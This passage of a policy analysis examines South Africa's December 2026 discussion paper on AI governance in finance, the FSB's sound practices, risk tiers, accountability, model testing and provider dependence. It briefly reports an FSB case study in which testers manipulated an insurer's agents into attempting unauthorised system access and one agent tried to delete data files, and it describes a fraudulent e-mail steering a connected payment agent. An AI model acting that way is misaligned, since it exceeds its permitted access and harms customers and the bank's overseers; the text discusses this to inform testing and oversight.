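The lack of a single responsible executive could cause trouble when something goes wrong. In the example, the head of personal lending chose the 12% cut-off, the IT department signed the contract, and the chief risk officer's staff checked the model. Each could reasonably say that the weekly-wage error was someone else's responsibility. The bank's board remains responsible, but it will rarely know about an individual model update.

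### If the system can also move money

Now suppose the bank replaces the scoring model with an AI agent that approves the loan, pays it out and collects the instalments. Capitec's agent, Pulse, does much less. While a customer's call is coming in, it searches logs and databases for about ten seconds and suggests the likely reason for the call to the bank's staff. If the suggestion is wrong, the employee can ask the customer, but a lending agent could send R40,000 to a fraudster before anyone notices its mistake.

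The duties to assess affordability, avoid discrimination and give reasons stay the same, because they apply to the lending decision. The rules on access and privileged accounts now matter too, but none of them clearly limits how much an AI agent may pay out without human approval, so the bank has to set a limit itself.

Credit law restricts how the agent may collect payments. Under section 90, a loan agreement may not give the bank a general right to take what the customer owes from the customer's other accounts. The bank may do so only through a standing debt arrangement or within the limits of section 124. An agent told to minimise missed payments might move R1,600 from a customer's savings account to cover an instalment. Without that authority, the bank would be acting unlawfully even if the customer owed the money. The agreement also may not require customers to hand over a PIN so that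 the agent can access their accounts.

The same section bars a lender from excluding liability for what "a person acting on behalf of the credit provider" does or says. This wording plainly dates from a time when only people made promises on a lender's behalf. An AI agent is not a person in law, so a bank might try to disclaim liability for its agent's promises, such as a promise that a customer could skip an instalment without charge. The attempt could still fail, because the Act also bans terms that deceive consumers or defeat its purposes.

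The limits on automated decisions may protect customers less well here, because they cover decisions that rest on a profile, such as a judgement that somebody is a poor credit risk. If the agent sends a loan to the wrong account because it misread a number, it has not profiled anyone, so the customer would have to rely on the bank's ordinary duties to correct errors.

An agent's mistakes affect a bank's capital requirement more directly than a scoring model's do. A misdirected payment is an operational loss, so any bank that uses its own loss data includes it in the ten-year average. The bank can subtract recovered money only once it has received it. If an agent wrongly paid out R100 million and the bank recovered R60 million, R40 million would remain in its loss record.

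## The discussion paper of December 2026

*Governance and regulatory considerations for AI in the South African financial sector* is a discussion paper by the FSCA, the Prudential Authority and the SARB. It discusses accountability for AI and the testing of AI models, two areas where the current rules have gaps. The paper was out by 2 December 2026, when Mawson reported on it. The three authorities want written submissions by late February 2027, which gives respondents about twelve weeks, including the December holidays.

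The paper does not require banks to change anything. According to the FSCA, it "does not prescribe regulatory requirements, propose policy positions, or set supervisory expectations". The lack of expectations matters because a supervisor's expectations can affect a bank almost as much as a rule. Supervisors can ask banks whether they have met the expectations in the Prudential Authority's April communication on AI-accelerated cyberattacks, but the discussion paper contains none. The existing standards still apply, so a bank that never tested its AI before using it cannot cite the ongoing consultation as a defence.

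The FSCA describes both the benefits of AI and the "governance gap" as "real and documented", but the authorities write in the paper that their findings "do not suggest that adoption should slow". They also write that AI could bring more people into the financial system, for example by scoring borrowers on alternative data or serving customers in more languages, but warn that badly designed systems could repeat past exclusion.

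### The guidance that the FSCA waited for

The FSCA wanted to see international guidance before the paper came out. In September, Whitehead (2026) wrote in *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports* that principles from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would inform the paper. The FSB published its final report on 15 October, about seven weeks before the South African paper.

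DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's 12 practices for financial institutions. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight each AI system from its selection onwards. The examples in the table are invented and apply the practices to an AI agent that approves and pays out loans.

| FSB practice | What a bank might do |
|---|---|
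| Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether it wants agents to approve loans at all |
| Governance and accountability | The bank names the person who answers for the agent |
| AI risk management | Staff record the agent and its risks alongside the bank's other risks |
| Organisational adaptability | Managers revisit the controls when agents gain new abilities |
| Risk assessment | Staff estimate the harm from wrong loans before launch and again later |
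| Technology selection | The bank checks whether a simpler scoring model would do |
| Data governance | Staff check that records of wages and debts are complete |
| Explainability and transparency | The bank can find out why the agent refused someone, or adds other controls |
| Performance management | Staff test the agent regularly |
| Human oversight | An employee approves every loan above a set amount |
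| Cyber and ICT security | Specialists try to trick the agent into paying a fraudster |
| Third-party risk management | The bank plans for the loss of the model's supplier |

The FSB is particularly worried about agents, which could act unpredictably, take unauthorised actions or disrupt the systems they connect to. In one of its case studies, people testing a large life insurer's agents could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this before any customer was harmed, which is a good argument for testing agents against deliberate attack as well as on ordinary work.

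The practices are voluntary. In a July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB said it did not intend to create an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. It wrote the practices mainly for boards and senior managers. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors, and its *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises institutions to compare their governance with them. That influence is already visible in South Africa, where the FSCA waited for the FSB before consulting.

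### What South Africans told the FSB

The FSB had published a draft in June and taken comments until 22 July. The South African responses are useful because they contain opinions, which the discussion paper does not.

The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that the practices made sense for large, well-resourced institutions in advanced economies but left practical gaps elsewhere. It complained that the FSB told firms to apply the practices in proportion to their size without showing how, so a small insurer could read all 12 and still not know what it had to do differently from a large bank. The case studies did not help, because almost all came from large international banks and a few global insurers, and all described successes. The FSCA thought supervisors would learn more from projects that had gone wrong.

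The regulator's strongest criticism was that a flexible framework can become voluntary in practice where supervisors are short of staff, because institutions pick the easiest items. It asked the FSB for a minimum baseline, "even a short list of non-negotiables", that no firm could avoid by arguing that it was too small.

The *Response to Consultation* from the Association for Savings and Investment South Africa (ASISA), which represents fund managers and life insurers, presents almost the opposite view. ASISA's members found the practices comprehensive and clear, and praised the FSB for avoiding a one-size-fits-all approach. The difference is understandable, because firms benefit from room to interpret the practices they have to follow, while a regulator overseeing thousands of firms needs practices specific enough to check.

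In the South African Insurance Association's *Response to Consultation*, the non-life insurers took a position between the two. They wanted minimum controls for every use of AI and stricter ones for systems that are important or autonomous, or that affect customers. They also asked the FSB to discourage separate structures for AI, so that firms could build the new controls into their existing risk management, auditing and purchasing processes.

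The insurers suggested that a firm should give each agent an identity and limited access rights, define which decisions it may make, monitor its behaviour and be able to shut it down safely. They also wanted a separate practice on orchestration, the software that assigns tasks to models and controls which tools each model may use. For example, a bank might carefully test a model that reads customers' e-mails and another that makes payments, and then connect them. A fraudulent e-mail could then trigger a payment, even though each model had passed its own test.

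The FSCA thought the FSB's draft gave AI agents too much attention. It argued that most South African institutions that use AI for decisions use older machine learning to score borrowers, detect fraud and monitor transactions. Firms might feel pressure to write policies on agents before they had dealt with bias and other basic faults in those models.

That was a fair description of what the 2024 survey could show, but it was becoming dated by July 2026 because large banks were already describing agents to the press. The FSB evidently did not share the FSCA's concern, since it added material on agents to the final version, along with more on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The practices remained voluntary for everyone, so the FSCA did not get its non-negotiables. If it still wants a baseline for South Africa, it will have to write one with the Prudential Authority.

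### Should regulators sort AI into risk tiers?

The authorities ask in the paper whether institutions should classify AI systems as high, medium or low risk, what accountability structures they need, and how they should manage model risk and outside suppliers. Van Rooyen also asks about reliance on a few AI providers. The authorities propose no answers, so the following table gives the main choices, drawn from the FSB's work, foreign practice and the South African responses.

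| Question | Lighter option | Stricter option | Who would bear most of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Each firm classifies its own AI | Regulators list the high-risk uses | Firms with many high-risk uses |
| Accountability | The board answers for everything | A named executive answers for each important system | Senior executives, and small firms with few of them |
| Model risk | Firms test AI like other software | Independent validators test high-risk models | Smaller banks without validators |
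| AI providers | Banks disclose whom they rely on | Banks keep a tested alternative | Banks, then their customers |

Tiers would let a bank spend its effort where mistakes do most harm. Suppose a bank has 87 AI systems, the number of uses that Standard Bank had approved by mid-2026, and puts 10 in the high tier, 25 in the middle and 52 in the low one. If a full review takes 30 working days, a medium one five and a light one half a day, the reviews take 451 days, or about two employees for a year. Full reviews of all 87 would take 2,610 days and about twelve employees. (The split and the review times are invented.)

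A firm with three AI systems would save very little time, but a published list of high-risk uses would tell it what the regulators care about. The FSCA found this missing from the FSB's draft.

The best argument against tiers is that a system's risk depends on details that a tier label doesn't show, such as whether a chatbot may waive fees. ASISA prefers to judge systems by characteristics such as autonomy, complexity and effect on customers, which would show these details. Tiers would also give firms a reason to classify systems too low. In the example, five wrongly classified systems among the 52 would each get half a day of review instead of the 30 days they needed.

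Regulators could combine the two approaches by listing a few uses that always count as high risk, such as refusing credit or moving customers' money, and letting firms classify the rest by their characteristics. Supervisors should then check the low tier first, since a dangerous system in the high tier already gets a proper review.

### Who should answer for an AI system?

Few dispute that a bank is responsible to its customers and regulators for the AI it uses, but it is not settled who inside the bank should be responsible. The South African Insurance Association wants boards and executives to deal with AI under their existing duties. The FSCA asked the FSB for more detail, with separate responsibility for the data, the model and the product that uses the model.

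That division would help with the faulty lending model that treated weekly wages as irregular income. One person would answer for the wage records, another for accepting the supplier's update and a third for the 12% cut-off in the lending app. But each could say that their own part worked as designed, so someone also has to answer for the combined result. The head of personal lending is the natural choice, because that person can switch the system off.

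Making a single executive responsible for all of a bank's AI would be simpler for a supervisor, who would know whom to call. But this executive would probably have no authority over lending, payments or the call centre, and might take the blame for other people's decisions. A drawback of naming individuals is that an executive whose career depends on a model may refuse to approve a useful one. At a small insurer, the same person might be responsible for data, model and application, so three titles would add paperwork without adding an independent check.

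The FSCA also told the FSB that a board as a whole should understand AI well enough to challenge managers, though not every director needs to be a specialist. It said firms with important AI systems should consider a technology committee or independent advisers. This would go further than the IT standard, which does not require directors to have technical knowledge. A small bank might find quarterly visits from an adviser more affordable than a new director.

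### How much testing do AI models need?

A bank could test an AI model like other software, checking before launch that it works as intended. The stricter approach is independent validation, which banks already use for the models that calculate their capital requirements.

South African conditions make independent validation more valuable. The FSCA pointed out that many people in developing economies have little or no banking history, so institutions there often train models on incomplete data. A model may then give someone who trades in cash a poor score because it lacks evidence about them. An overseas supplier's validation report won't show this problem if the supplier tested the model on European borrowers.

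The FSCA warned that customer-facing AI built mainly on English text will put speakers of other languages at a disadvantage, and South Africa has twelve official languages. A bank could test for this cheaply by putting the same 200 questions to its chatbot in English, isiZulu and Afrikaans and comparing the number of correct answers. If the chatbot got 190 right in English and 150 in isiZulu, the bank would know that customers using isiZulu were getting worse information.

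The case against requiring validation of every AI system is that too few people can do it. Banks already compete for the same specialists, and such a rule would have some of them examining meeting summarisers while a fraud model remained unvalidated. Smaller banks would suffer most because they could not match larger banks' salaries. They might rely on consultants, or stop using AI that would have helped their customers.

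ASISA gave the FSB an example in which light testing seems sufficient. A South African asset manager uses an AI assistant to find and analyse information for its investment team. The assistant cannot trade, publish research, contact outsiders or change investment records, and staff verify its output before relying on it. The limits on what the assistant can do replace much of the testing, but only as long as staff actually verify its output.

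The regulator and the industry disagree more about explainability. The FSCA argued that when AI has a large effect on consumers, poor explainability "can be a regulatory breach" and not only a technical problem. The FSB's practice is less strict: to favour explainable models where appropriate and add other controls where transparency is limited. A bank might reasonably prefer a less explainable fraud model if it stops more theft, because a customer whose card is blocked can resolve this by phone. A refused mortgage is harder to put right, so the FSCA's position is more convincing for mortgage decisions.

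### Do firms depend on too few AI providers?

The discussion paper extends the regulators' concern about cloud suppliers to the companies that make AI models. In its response to the FSB, the FSCA described the risk as partly political. Most of the leading models come from a few countries, so a foreign government could affect South African banks' access to them. A bank that replaced one American model with another would still face this political risk.

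The easiest remedy is for banks to disclose which AI models they depend on, for example in their outsourcing returns. The FSCA told the FSB that firms often don't know this themselves, because suppliers build AI into ordinary products and employees use AI tools without telling anyone. A bank would therefore have to question its suppliers, which might take weeks the first time and much less after that. But even an excellent list of dependencies would give the regulator no protection if a provider failed.

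A tested alternative could help a bank keep operating if an AI model failed, and it could be simpler than the model it replaced. A bank that lost its AI fraud model could rely for two days on simple rules, such as holding any payment above R20,000 to a new recipient. The rules would block more honest customers and miss more thieves, but payments would continue. The bank would have to spend money every year keeping the rules up to date and practising the change, even though it might never need them.

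The South African Insurance Association suggested that firms should be able to suspend an AI system without the supplier's help. This protects customers from a system that is doing harm, but it is useful only if the bank has another way to do the work.

A limit on how many banks may use one provider would be the strictest option and probably the worst. Regulators would have to tell some banks to buy a model that those banks considered inferior, and the banks would then miss more fraud against their customers. Limits would make more sense if independent suppliers in different countries offered several equally good models. Chinese companies publish models that banks can download, which widens the choice somewhat, but these models are some months behind the best American ones.

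### The case for and against tougher rules

*South African Financial Regulators Open Consultation on AI in Banking and Insurance* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the consultation also covers whether the rules should be tougher. The consultation's questions on tiers, accountability and testing depend partly on the answer, since the regulators could address any of these topics in a binding standard or a guidance notice.

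The best argument against new rules is that banks already have the relevant duties. FAnews argued that better oversight of AI does not have to produce a "slew of new regulations", because South African conduct regulation is based on six outcomes for treating customers fairly. A bank that misleads a customer breaks the same principle whether it does so through an employee or a chatbot. The law firm Michalsons also thinks current regulations address many AI risks, though it sees a need for stronger monitoring, updated policies and better human oversight.

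General duties do little for applicants who never learn that a model wrongly refused them. A specific duty to test models would help them more than another statement of principle. The FSCA's request for non-negotiables suggests that it leans towards at least a few firm rules, though it proposes none in the joint paper. The Prudential Authority's comments to the FSB, on AI inventories and documentation, were milder.

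*Why Strong AI Oversight and Governance Will Shape The Future* (2026), an opinion article by a compliance manager at the crypto company Yellow Card, claims that forward-thinking organisations treat the regulators' existing guidance as effectively binding. It says they are building model inventories and validation processes now because adding controls later costs more. That is plausible for large banks, but the article names no firm that does this. A rule would make a difference at the firms that do little.

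The paper was only days old in early December, and Mawson's account quotes no bank, consumer group or academic. The industry associations' comments to the FSB are therefore the best indication of what firms will write in February. There is no comparable guide to what consumers will say. The FSCA told the FSB that people in developing economies often have fewer alternative products and less practical access to redress, but this is a regulator's view rather than evidence from someone whose loan application an AI refused. Small consumer groups may also struggle to prepare a technical submission over the holidays.

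### How Britain supervises AI models

Britain, for example, takes an approach between general duties and a law on AI. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, published five principles on model risk that took effect in May 2024. The principles are technology-neutral, so the PRA applies them to simple statistical formulas and AI models alike.

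Under the principles, the PRA expects a bank to identify its models and sort them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them carefully, have them independently validated, and limit the damage from models with known weaknesses. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework. The principles apply to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and they cover those banks' other models too.

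South Africa's approval process, by contrast, covers only the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Under the British approach, the lending model that misread weekly wages would be in the bank's inventory, probably in a high tier. Independent validators would examine any significant update, and if they didn't, the senior manager would have to explain why to the PRA. The British approach doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so a bank can't avoid the work by calling its system "advanced analytics".

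The approach is less complete for AI that does more than calculate. Validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but they have no such comparison for an agent that handles a complaint in nine steps, any of which might be reasonable. The PRA made AI one of its supervisory priorities in 2026, so it can question banks about such systems without first writing a new rule. In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests.

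The Prudential Authority could adopt the British principles fairly easily for the large banks, because they already have validators for their capital models and the Authority already plans a discussion paper on model governance. If the Authority applied the principles only to banks that use internal capital models, as the PRA does, it would exempt the smallest banks and still cover most of the sector's assets. The principles would not protect customers of smaller lenders, so the FSCA would need something simpler for those firms.

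### The national AI policy

In August 2024 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a national AI policy framework that envisaged engagement by sector, and the FSCA presents the discussion paper as part of that engagement. A draft policy followed, with comments due by 10 June 2026.

The draft would keep existing regulators rather than replace them with a single AI regulator. The law firm Deneys reports that the SARB, the FSCA, the Information Regulator and the Competition Commission would each keep distinct responsibilities and work with proposed new AI bodies. A National AI Regulatory Forum, coordinated by the department, would bring them together. The draft also gives human judgement priority over AI-generated decisions, which Deneys reads as a reason for financial firms to have robust human review of AI credit assessments.

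This would leave the current division of work mostly in place. The forum could be useful if the regulators told one another about complaints, since each may see only part of a failure such as the weekly-wage error. It could also add another meeting without achieving much. Even the two financial regulators still need to clarify who is responsible for what. The FSCA told the FSB that model risk, data and suppliers fall between its responsibilities and the Prudential Authority's, and that the international practices do not help divide them.

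The policy does not appear to be final. On 24 November 2026 TechCentral reported that officials had not kept members of Parliament informed about it, and a week later the FSCA was still referring to the 2024 framework. The financial regulators do not need to wait for it, because their power to make standards comes from the *Financial Sector Regulation Act*. But if they define "high risk" first and the government later defines it differently, a bank with 87 AI systems might have to classify each of them twice. The authorities could make this less likely by using the same list of high-risk uses from the start.

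### When rules could arrive

The discussion paper took about a year to appear and came within the period the regulators had announced, though only just.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The FSCA and Prudential Authority promise a discussion paper |
| Mid-2026 | The press expects the paper in the second half of the year and a framework no earlier than the start of 2027 |
| June 2026 | The FSB publishes its draft practices |
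| September 2026 | The FSCA is waiting for the FSB's final version |
| 15 October 2026 | The FSB publishes it |
| By 2 December 2026 | The South African paper is out |
| Late February 2027 | Comments close |

The African Mirror wrote that a formal framework was "not expected before early 2027", which left open how much later it might come. Comments close in late February, so the regulators can hardly take account of them and publish a framework by the end of March.

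*FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands* (Malinga, 2026) reported in late September that the FSCA was developing an AI framework, so readers might also have expected something sooner from that regulator. But the article describes the framework as part of a programme to make the FSCA itself more automated and data-driven, so it may deal mainly with the FSCA's own use of AI.

A binding standard is several years away. The regulators have to read the submissions, decide what they want and write a draft, which could easily take until the end of 2027. If they then held one round of comment, submitted the draft to Parliament in 2028 and gave firms a year to prepare, the standard would bind banks from the second half of 2029. If the process took as long as it did for the cybersecurity standard, the new standard would not bind them until the middle of 2031.

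Guidance could come much sooner, perhaps in late 2027 or early 2028, because it does not have to go through Parliament. The Prudential Authority could also send all banks a directive on AI under the Banks Act, as it did on cloud computing in 2018. The directive would be binding but would not cover insurers or investment firms. The regulators could instead add clauses on AI to the joint standards on outsourcing and operational resilience that they are already developing. Those clauses would deal with suppliers and outages, leaving explanations and unfair refusals for later.

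AI models will change several times before the earliest of these dates, so a standard that named today's products would be out of date when it took effect. That is the best reason to base the standard on what a system is allowed to do, such as refuse credit or move money. The delay also strengthens the case for issuing a short list of firm requirements soon, since the regulators could add to it later and would not need to settle every question in the paper first.
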